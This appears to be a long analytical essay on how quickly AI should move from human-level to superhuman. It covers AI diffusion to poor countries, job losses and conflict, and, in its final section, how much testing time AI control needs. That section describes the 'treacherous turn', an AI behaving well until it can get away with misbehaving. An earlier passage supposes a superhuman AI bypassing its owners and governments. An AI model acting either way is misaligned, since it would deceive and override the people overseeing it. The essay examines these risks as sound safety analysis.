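Covid-19 vaccines show that a new technology can take months to reach people even when designing it takes days. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days. Britain gave the first dose of Pfizer's vaccine outside a trial on 8 December. Most of the eleven months in between went on testing and manufacturing. A superhuman AI could have saved Moderna at most two days of design, though it might also have planned quicker trials and better factories.

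The first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain's first dose. By historical standards that is hardly a lag at all, but use was extremely unequal. These are the approximate shares of people who had received at least one dose:

| Date | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 50% | 1% |
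| End of 2021 | 75% | 9% |
| End of 2022 | 80% | 25% |
| End of 2023 | 80% | 33% |

Rich countries ordered most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines before the trials were over. COVAX, led by the World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research coalition CEPI, was meant to pool orders so that every country could protect its most vulnerable people at about the same time. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. It had relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports that spring when its own cases surged.

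By the end of 2021, more vaccine doses were available, but many arrived too close to expiry to use. In December alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason. Some health services also lacked the refrigerators and staff to distribute vaccines quickly.

COVAX closed at the end of 2023, having delivered nearly 2 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi estimated that COVAX had prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. In the 92 poorer countries eligible for donor-funded doses, 57% of people had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. Those 92 include India and other middle-income countries, and coverage was much lower in the very poorest.

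Lower demand explains some of the remaining gap. Poor countries have younger populations, who were in less danger from the virus, and many people there had already caught it by the time vaccines were plentiful. But lower demand does not explain the gap in 2021, when rich countries were vaccinating healthy teenagers while nurses in Africa were still waiting for doses.

Software can reach poor countries more easily than medicine because many countries can run the same program at once, whereas each dose can be given only once. But the abundance described in F4 would also include medicines, machines and energy, which somebody has to make and deliver.

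### Who uses AI now

Chatbots have spread to poorer countries with almost no lag. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

Microsoft publishes the most comprehensive figures on use, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) with the Global South (broadly, the rest). The second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release.

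| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North are still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. At the pace of the past year, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level.

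Income explains much of the difference between countries. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, which sets out Microsoft's method, found a strong but far from perfect correlation between AI use and GDP. In the first quarter of 2026, the United States, where many of the leading models come from, ranked 21st in AI use at 31.3%, while the United Arab Emirates reached 70.1%. South Africa, at 23.1% according to IT-Online, was slightly ahead of Japan.

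These figures are estimates based on activity on Microsoft's platforms, scaled up to whole populations. They are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). They also don't distinguish between somebody who asked a chatbot one question and a programmer who uses one all day.

Data from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, come closer to measuring intensity. In September 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index compared each country's use of Claude with the amount expected from its population. Singapore used 4.6 times as much as expected, Indonesia 0.36 times, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Per person, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria. One company's customers are a poor sample of all AI users, and coding makes up a larger share of use in countries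 where Claude is less popular. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that differences between countries were well explained by GDP per person and that there was little sign of low-use countries catching up, whereas use across American states was converging.

Businesses show a similar pattern. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. In a World Bank survey of six developing economies, one in five small firms used chatbots, but mostly to look things up, write and translate.

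### What holds use back

In Microsoft's figures, 89% of people in the Global South have electricity, compared with 98% in the North. The shares with internet access are 66% and 90%, and the shares with basic digital skills are 48% and 70%. If only people with those skills use AI, about 32% of them do so in the South and 39% in the North. On that assumption, most of the gap in AI use comes from the South's larger share of people without basic digital skills.

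Conditions in some places are much worse than the averages. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). About 900 million people in the region are offline.

Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that fewer people use AI in places such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little written material for training AI, even after allowing for GDP and internet access. Even a model that works in the local language can give bad advice if its training data comes from elsewhere. The World Bank describes a medical AI in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from patients in rich countries.

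Computing power is even scarcer. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are suitable for AI. People can use a chatbot that runs on computers abroad, but they need a good connection and somebody has to pay for it. At the common price of $20 a month, a subscription would cost more than a third of the average income in Malawi.

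Models that are free to download remove part of that cost. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or retrain the models. A developer in Nairobi could adapt one to Swahili and keep using it even if its maker went bankrupt or stopped serving Kenya. The World Bank recommends that poor countries build on open models, including Qwen, instead of spending billions to develop their own. DeepSeek's chatbot is also free to use, and Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions.

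When a model's weights are free, users pay no licence fee, but the largest and most capable models still need expensive chips and a steady power supply. Small models can run offline on cheap devices, and they are good enough for narrow tasks such as reading an eye scan.

Companies might also stop publishing their best models, for example if the Chinese government treated a superhuman model as a military asset or feared what foreigners would do with it. If companies published human-level models but not superhuman ones, poor countries could use human-level AI freely throughout the interval but would then have to buy or request access to superhuman AI. They would face this sooner if the interval were short.

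### Could superhuman AI clear the way itself?

Every technology in the historical data needed people to build, sell and repair it, but superhuman AI might not. It could design solar panels and batteries that cost a fraction of what they do today, plan the factories, and direct robots that build more robots. Productive capacity that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If shortages of skill and capital caused the past delays, a technology that supplied both might spread very differently.

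Current AI gives this idea some support. Microsoft credits better performance in local languages with much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 34% in Japan and 31% in Laos. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that pupils gained nearly a year of learning for as little as $5 each. The Bank thinks AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

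Better software can overcome a language barrier because the barrier is partly in the software. But a power line needs copper, land and permission, so even an AI that could design and build one would still depend on the people who control those things.

The owners of superhuman AI would have to sell its products at prices poor people could pay, or give them away. Even very low prices might be too high for people who had lost their wages. The owners' governments would have to allow exports of the machines and models, even to countries friendly with a rival, and the receiving governments would have to let them in. Rulers who profit from import monopolies might refuse, like the interest groups Comin and Mestieri mention. An honest government might hesitate to let a foreign company's AI run its electricity supply, since the company could later threaten to switch it off.

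Abundance would at least make it easier for rich countries to afford to help poor ones. If the world economy grew tenfold, from roughly $110 trillion a year to $1,100 trillion, 1% of it would provide about $15,000 a year for each of the 700 million or so people in low-income countries, many times their present income. But rich countries might not agree to share benefits on that scale. In 2021 they secured Covid-19 vaccines for their own people first, even though some vaccines cost only a few dollars a dose and rich countries had a selfish reason to share them, since new variants could emerge anywhere.

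A superhuman AI that wanted to help might be able to bypass reluctant owners and governments. But many states would fight to prevent an AI from overruling governments, so this route to abundance could cause a war.

### What a shorter interval would save

If the interval between human-level and superhuman AI were shorter, poor countries would sooner get anything that only superhuman AI could invent, perhaps a cure for a disease or a far cheaper source of power. An earlier invention would move the whole curve on Comin and Mestieri's graph to the left but not up, so a poor country might still use the technology half as intensively as rich countries do.

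Even the gain in time may be smaller than the earlier estimate implies, because a country can build power lines and train nurses before superhuman AI arrives. The estimated thirteen-year wait was the sum of a three-year interval and a ten-year lag, which would be right only if no preparation began during the interval. Suppose a country needs ten years of such work before most of its people can benefit, and starts when AI reaches human level. The table shows how long they would wait from that point, depending on how much superhuman AI speeds up the remaining work.

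| Interval | No faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10 years | 5.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Three years | 10 years | 6.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Fifteen years | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |

If superhuman AI does not speed up the work of getting new technology to poor countries, cutting the interval from three years to six months saves no time. If it doubles the pace, the cut saves people only about one and a quarter years of waiting. The saving comes close to the full two and a half years only if AI can do most of the building and the people in charge allow it to. Avoiding a fifteen-year interval saves more, at least five years in every column. On these assumptions, the poverty argument is a much better reason to prefer three years to fifteen than to prefer six months to three years.

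People in poor countries would still benefit from AI during a longer interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Tools like the Ghanaian tutor already help people, and human-level AI could do more, including some of the building.

All this assumes that the country keeps investing while it waits. If its people lost work and tax revenue collapsed as a result, the government might have to stop investing, and a longer interval would then give the country no head start.

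## Lost work, falling incomes and violence in poor countries

People who still have work can wait several years for superhuman AI without much harm, but people who have lost their work and have nothing else to live on cannot. The poverty argument depends on the assumptions that AI takes away a large part of paid work in poor countries (F1), that nobody replaces the lost income (F2) and that violence follows (F3). Goertzel's scenario, in which half the world farms without money, roughly matches F1 and F2 combined.

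### Jobs within AI's reach

Economists call a job exposed if AI could do a good part of its tasks. Several recent estimates use an index from a Polish research institute and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. They scored how easily generative AI could automate each of nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI models. AI could take over most of a job if nearly all its tasks score high, but if the scores vary widely, a person would probably keep the job and use AI for parts of it.

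*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied this index to 135 countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made an earlier estimate in January 2024, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. The World Bank counts separately the jobs that generative AI could automate.

| Share of jobs | Poorer countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI (IMF, 2024) | 26% (low-income) | 60% |
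| Exposed to generative AI (ILO, 2025) | 11% (low-income) | 34% |
| Exposed to generative AI (Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026) | 15% (low-income) | 32% |
| Open to automation (World Bank, 2026) | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) | 14.2% |

The estimates give different levels of exposure because they define it differently, but all of them find two to three times as much in rich countries as in poor ones. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality. A woman who sells tomatoes from her own stall can't be laid off, but she will sell fewer if her customers lose their jobs.

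Even the low figures may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that an accountant in Malawi does the same tasks as one in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues checked this against skills surveys and found that workers in developing countries do much less of the analytical work that generative AI is best at, even in the same occupations.

But these estimates are for generative AI, while the poverty argument is about human-level AI, which by definition could do most intellectual work. The World Bank projects that the exposed share of jobs in low- and middle-income countries will reach 25% by 2035 if progress is moderate, and more than 50% if AI also learns routine manual work. In the poorest countries, F1 therefore depends on cheap, capable robots as well as software. It is more plausible in middle-income countries with many office workers, which are not the countries Goertzel was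 most worried about.

### Less to lose and less to gain

A country where few jobs are exposed to AI has fewer jobs to lose to it, but also less work that AI could improve. According to the World Bank, AI could make almost as large a share of jobs more productive in developing countries (16.2%) as in rich ones (18.7%). But many of the workers in those jobs in developing countries lack an adequate internet connection. Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in jobs open to automation usually have one, even in low-income countries, because they tend to work in offices. AI could therefore replace office clerks before it helps nurses or shopkeepers.

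Office work also matters more than its share of employment suggests. It makes up a large part of the good jobs in poor countries, and it helped many women into paid work in today's rich countries. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

Slow gains could create resentment even if nobody became poorer. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises yearly growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. People in developing economies would be better off than without AI, but their economies would take about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, instead of about 25 at the old rates.

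### Call centres and other outsourced work

AI in rich countries could most directly destroy jobs in poorer ones by replacing outsourced work. The World Bank reports that the number of jobs going to developing countries on one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, with the steepest falls in work that AI does easily. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job advertisements by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Across all jobs at South Asian firms, advertisements fell by only 1.6% after ChatGPT's release, and they fell more at multinationals than at local companies.

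Other studies find that AI has no effect on outsourcing, or increases it, since AI makes the workers abroad more productive too. A study of job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025 found a clear fall in rich countries after ChatGPT's release, but elsewhere the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Job advertisements give an incomplete picture of poor countries, where many people find work through relatives or at the roadside.

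Any damage should show up early in the Philippines, where the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, roughly 8% of the economy. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the industry's employment still grew by 3.7% that year. The industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of nearly 10% a year, so it may simply have been too ambitious.

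Punongbayan adds that the total does not measure AI's effect, because the industry might have hired more people without AI. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, describes export revenue that is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if each worker were handling more calls. Such a slowdown would first hurt school-leavers and graduates who never get hired, and counts of dismissals do not include them.

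People who lose work to AI would be competing with many others for jobs. The World Bank expects 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets to reach working age over the next decade, but only about 420 million new jobs. So far AI has made that shortage slightly worse in a few occupations, and mass unemployment caused by AI is still a forecast.

### What a small payment would cost Malawi

Suppose the forecast came true and a low-income country such as Malawi wanted to pay everyone a basic income. Malawi has about 22 million people. In 2024 its GDP was about $11 billion, or $500 a person. The government collected about $1.4 billion in tax, or 13% of GDP, and received about $1.3 billion in aid.

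A payment of $10 a month to everyone would cost $2.6 billion a year, or 24% of GDP. That is nearly all of the country's tax revenue and aid combined, so almost nothing would be left for schools, clinics, police or debt. Paying only adults would halve the cost, but that would still be almost as much as the government raises in tax. The aid is also less secure than it was, because the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

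Low-income countries spend an average of 1.6% of GDP on all social protection, according to the World Bank. In Malawi, that share would come to about 67 cents per person per month.

Supporting only people who lose their jobs would be much cheaper at first. Malawi has roughly 8 million workers. If 5% lost their work and the government paid each of them $50 a month, it would cost $240 million a year, or 2.2% of GDP. That would more than double a typical low-income country's spending on social protection, but a determined government could probably manage it with some outside help. If 30% lost their work, the cost would be 13% of GDP, about as much as Malawi collects in taxes.

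The World Bank calls the cost of wider protection "real but manageable". It suggests that governments could redirect part of their subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which total 8% of world GDP. But most of that total is the estimated cost of damage that polluters do not pay for, which governments can't spend on protection.

So the first half of F2 holds for a large loss of work, since a country like Malawi could not pay for it alone. Rich countries could afford to give the same $10 a month to all of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries, which would cost $84 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Whether they would pay depends on politics, and Goertzel's pessimism about that is hard to refute with a cost estimate.

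### From lost income to civil war

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but that alone does not show that poverty causes war. War also damages economies, and a corrupt or weak government may cause both poverty and war. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) therefore uses rainfall, which affects incomes but is not affected by war.

They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Most of these countries depended heavily on farming, and in the median country farmers irrigated only 1% of cropland, so dry years hurt the economy. They estimated how much of each country's economic growth came from changes in rainfall, then tested whether that part of growth predicted civil conflict. They counted a civil conflict when fighting between a government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in a year. A five-point drop in growth raised the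 probability of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Conflict occurred in 27% of the country-years they studied, so this was an increase of roughly half.

The effect was about as large in the richer and more democratic African countries as in the others. Miguel and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that armed groups find recruits more easily when young men have no better way to earn a living, and that weak states cannot stop these groups. They had too little data on unemployment or inequality to test this.

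In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on their paper, Ciccone (2011) objected to the use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. If a region usually gets 100 centimetres of rain, gets 130 one year and returns to 100 the next, its rainfall has dropped by 23%, but there is no drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead of the change, he found that conflict was more likely two years after unusually wet years and no more likely after dry ones. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

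Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the original result also holds when amounts of rain are used. An earlier reply, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, had attributed Ciccone's findings to faulty code, outdated conflict data and unsuitable statistical methods. The 12-point estimate is therefore far from settled, and it would be a mistake to assume that the same figure applies to AI.

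Rain is an imperfect model for job loss because it usually comes back. Ciccone notes that changes in commodity prices last much longer, which makes them a closer parallel to AI replacing an industry. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used them to study Colombia's civil war. When world coffee prices fell by about two thirds between 1997 and 2003, violence rose more in coffee-growing districts than elsewhere, with about 18% more guerrilla attacks and 31% more paramilitary attacks. Oil had the opposite effect, with paramilitary attacks increasing in oil-producing districts when the price rose.

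Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to who earns the money. Coffee farming employs many people, so a fall in the price of coffee cuts wages and makes joining an armed group more attractive. Oil production employs few, so a rise in the price of oil does little for wages but gives armed groups more to steal. AI could do both kinds of damage at once, by lowering wages and concentrating income in data centres and mines and among those who control them.

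Later work supports this distinction better than a general rule that falling incomes cause war. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) examined export prices across developing countries and found little sign that price shocks start new wars, though higher prices seemed to make existing ones shorter and less deadly. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) pooled 46 natural experiments. On average, price changes had no clear effect, but higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it.

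How losses are distributed may matter as much as their size. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output. It found that groups were more likely to fight the government if they were much poorer or much richer than their country's average, or if they had no share of political power. On this account, an AI shock that impoverished one region or ethnic group would be more dangerous than the same loss spread evenly.

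Unlike the Colombian coffee picker, the unemployed call-centre worker is likely to be educated, to live in a city and to be far from any guerrilla camp. Her anger might lead to unrest more like Sri Lanka's in 2022, when the country ran out of foreign currency for fuel and medicine and huge crowds drove the president from office. The crisis was serious, but few people died. F3 is plausible for unrest of this kind, and for civil war in places that already have armed groups, but the studies give no reason to expect war wherever incomes fall.

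### Quarrels between rich and poor states

All these studies concern violence within countries. Miguel and colleagues explicitly left wars between states for later research, and studies of rainfall in Kenya or coffee prices in Colombia can't show whether a poorer Kenya would turn against the United States. The only evidence on tension between rich and poor countries comes from historical cases, which suggest that poor countries seldom achieve much by confronting rich ones.

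In 1974 developing countries used their majority at the United Nations to call for a "New International Economic Order", with better prices for their exports and more control over foreign companies. Rich countries mostly ignored it. In the 1980s, Latin American governments that could not repay Western banks discussed acting together, but each ended up negotiating alone during a decade of falling incomes. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 did hurt rich countries, but it was a response to a war with Israel, and the countries behind it had oil that everybody needed.

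Some developing countries have leverage of that kind over AI. The World Bank calculates that developing countries supply about half of world exports of the goods used to build AI systems, with China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand the largest exporters. But these countries gain the most from selling such goods, so they have the least reason to stop, while Malawi, which does have a grievance, lacks that leverage.

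The clearest current dispute, by contrast, is over American plans to restrict offshore call centres, including the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (June 2026) described the Philippines and India preparing to fight these plans. Punongbayan warns in The Straits Times that companies might put off expanding in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. If AI made office work scarce in rich countries too, their governments would have more reason to keep the remaining jobs at home. Poor countries would then lose jobs to restrictions backed by rich countries' voters as well as to AI.

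### Losing jobs slowly

The case for a long interval is that economies cope better when jobs disappear gradually. In a 2023 collection of forecasts by Imagining the Digital Future, an American research centre, one contributor argued that if AI replaced jobs slowly enough, the extra wealth could pay for a minimum income for much of the world. He expected poor countries to gain too little to fund such an income, but also to suffer less, because fewer of their people do knowledge work.

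More time certainly helps countries set up payments for people who lose their work. Three out of four people in low-income countries would receive nothing if they lost their jobs, according to the World Bank, and building a system that can pay them usually takes years. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a savings scheme that people without formal jobs can join by mobile phone, took five years to reach 3 million savers. Togo sent emergency payments quickly when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but only because mobile money was already widespread.

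It is less obvious that spreading a loss over time reduces violence. Suppose the Philippines lost all its outsourcing revenue, about 8% of the economy. This would cut growth by 8 percentage points in a single year if it happened within six months, by about 2.7 points a year over three years, or by half a point a year over fifteen. If violence rises in proportion to lost growth, as in the African study's model, the total added risk is the same in each case. A slower loss is safer only if people find other work in the meantime, governments support them, or small losses do less than proportionate harm. People seem likely to find other work over fifteen years, but very unlikely to within six months.

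In a simple model that combines these factors, AI removes the jobs of 30 in every 100 workers at an even pace over the interval. Hardship lasts until a working safety net exists or the benefits of superhuman AI reach most people, whichever comes first. As before, the country needs ten years of preparation to receive those benefits, and superhuman AI may speed up whatever preparation remains when it arrives. The table gives the total years without work or support per 100 workers.

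| Assumption | Six months | Three years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety net, preparation no faster | 293 | 255 | 225 |
| No safety net, preparation twice as fast | 150 | 150 | 225 |
| No safety net, preparation ten times as fast | 36 | 66 | 225 |
| Safety net after five years, preparation twice as fast | 143 | 105 | 25 |
| Safety net after five years, preparation ten times as fast | 36 | 66 | 25 |

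A short interval does best if governments never build a safety net and superhuman AI delivers its benefits very quickly. If governments build one within five years, a fifteen-year interval does best in both cases, because most workers still have their jobs when the payments start. A three-year interval never does better than both of the others.

These results assume that jobs would disappear more slowly if the interval were longer, which may not be true. If all 30 jobs disappeared as soon as AI reached human level, a fifteen-year interval would never be the better option, and without a safety net it would mean 450 years of hardship for every 100 workers. Jobs at local firms would probably disappear slowly, since those firms are slow to adopt AI. Outsourced jobs could disappear much faster, because the customers who decide whether to replace them are in rich countries.

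Somebody would also have to pay for the safety net during a long interval. If Malawi's economy grew by 4.9% a year, the optimistic rate for developing countries, it would double in fifteen years. Giving 30% of its growing workforce $50 a month each would then cost about 9% of GDP, compared with 13% today. That is still well above the 6.4% of GDP that upper-middle-income countries, which are many times richer, now spend on all their social protection.

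## What current AI systems show about the time that control needs

A slower transition might give a poor country time to build a safety net, and it could also give people time to learn to control AI. According to premises G1 and G2, people find faults in AI mainly by using it, and they must find them early because faults in superhuman AI would be much harder to survive. Researchers can't check this on superhuman AI yet, but they can measure how fast today's systems improve and how often they misbehave.

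### The case for small steps

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, made an early argument that a slow takeoff should be safer. Safety researchers at the time did not know what form human-level AI would take, so much of their work might prove useless. In a slow takeoff they would be able to study nearly human-level systems, which could make their work several times more valuable.

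In a slower takeoff, far more people would also work on safety. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that once the danger looked close, public support for this work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of work could become perhaps hundreds of times larger. Some of it has to be done in sequence, and a slower takeoff leaves time for more steps. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so the world would be less likely to depend on a single AI that might have a hidden fault. However, Cotton-Barratt and Ord were not sure that having many rival systems would be good overall.

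To illustrate how much the extra time might help, suppose six generations of AI separate human-level from superhuman AI. Each has one serious fault, and testers and users have a 20% chance of finding it in any month. The last column assumes that a third of the faults cannot appear until a stronger system exists.

| Interval | Time per generation | Chance of finding a fault before the next generation | If a third of faults stay hidden |
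|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 month | 20% | 13% |
| Three years | 6 months | 74% | 49% |
| Fifteen years | 2.5 years | Over 99% | 67% |

Having three years instead of six months provides most of the benefit. Another twelve years adds much less, and no amount of time helps with faults that stay hidden.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should try to make a slow takeoff more likely, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because little other work would get done in time if takeoff were fast. They also suggested that an AI modelled closely on the brain might be too hard to understand to improve itself quickly, and they thought this might be a reason to prefer it. Large neural networks have since turned out to be hard to understand too, but developers have still improved them quickly.

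### What extra time cannot buy

Testing a weak AI helps people control a stronger one only if the two have similar faults. The worst case is what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Testers can learn little about whether an AI will try to deceive them by studying a predecessor that was too weak to do so.

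Splitting the transition into small steps also makes it safer only if people learn something between steps and act on it. If they don't, ten steps that each carry a 1% risk of disaster together carry a 9.6% risk, about the same as one leap with a 10% risk. People might instead become complacent, since every step that ends without a disaster makes those who warned of one look foolish.

A long interval also gives criminals and terrorists more years with powerful AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that they would not need the best system. A model good enough to help design a pathogen or run a crippling cyberattack would probably become widely available before effective global safeguards were in place. A shorter interval would end this exposure sooner only if superhuman AI protected people from such attacks. If it just made the attacks easier, a shorter interval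 would bring a greater danger sooner.

The third objection is that computing power builds up during a delay and allows a jump afterwards, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given performance to about a third each year. If governments stopped large training runs for three years while companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms at those rates, the first run afterwards could be equivalent to one about 2,500 times as large as the last run before the halt. By the same measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much computing power as GPT-2, released four years earlier. Counted in factors of ten, the jump after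 the halt would be more than half as big.

That is probably too high, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. The objection also applies much more to a halt than to slow progress. Developers who keep training slightly better models throughout a fifteen-year interval use their computing power as they go, so they build up much less unused capacity.

### The pace of improvement

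Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI ability into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

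The record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, in line with the trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. At the earlier pace, that 12-point gain would have taken about ten months instead of five. A single score can easily be off by three points, so it is too early to say that the trend has steepened.

New AI models now overtake each other quickly. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year after its release in March 2023, but between December 2025 and June 2026, a new model took the record about every six weeks. Competitors are also close behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, a level no model had reached before March of that year. Four months gives a leading developer little time for extra safety work before competitors catch up.

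AI has not progressed equally fast in every area. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: Epoch's general capabilities index, an index of mathematical ability, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. These three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train a model on its own successes. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but there was only about a year of earlier data for it.

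This unevenness is bad for control. AI may speed up work on making systems stronger more than work on making them safe, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a model has good intentions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Much safety research is similarly open-ended work.

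According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, which they both hope and fear would radically speed up progress. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new model helped its engineers finish software projects that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that it produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Both achievements fall short of building a successor, but they use skills that doing so would require.

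### When feedback runs away

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 argument for a slow takeoff, asks in his 2026 paper what it would take for AI that improves AI to set off an intelligence explosion. Many economists' models start from an equation like this:

rate of improvement = k × capability^r

Here k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above 1, the equation makes capability infinite by a particular date, which Ord calls singular growth. He doubts that anyone expects a real system to reach infinity, but if the equation held even for a while, AI could improve enormously in a very short time.

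Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to design, train and test one system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and singular growth is impossible however much each generation improves on the last.

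Singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. If they instead take 2 years, 1 year, two thirds of a year, half a year and so on, in proportion to the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the total time eventually exceeds any limit and there is no singular growth. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements don't shrink so quickly that their total stays below a ceiling.

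Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring the time between AI generations close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that alone would probably not take it far. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, then settle at a much faster but steady growth rate, and finally level off.

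Suppose the first generation takes a year to develop, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and none can take less than a month. Developers would finish five generations in the first two years and then twelve a year. With the same 20% monthly chance of finding a fault as before, people would have a 93% chance of finding one in a system that was replaced after a year, but only a 20% chance in one that was replaced after a month. They would therefore have the least time to test the most capable systems, where faults matter most.

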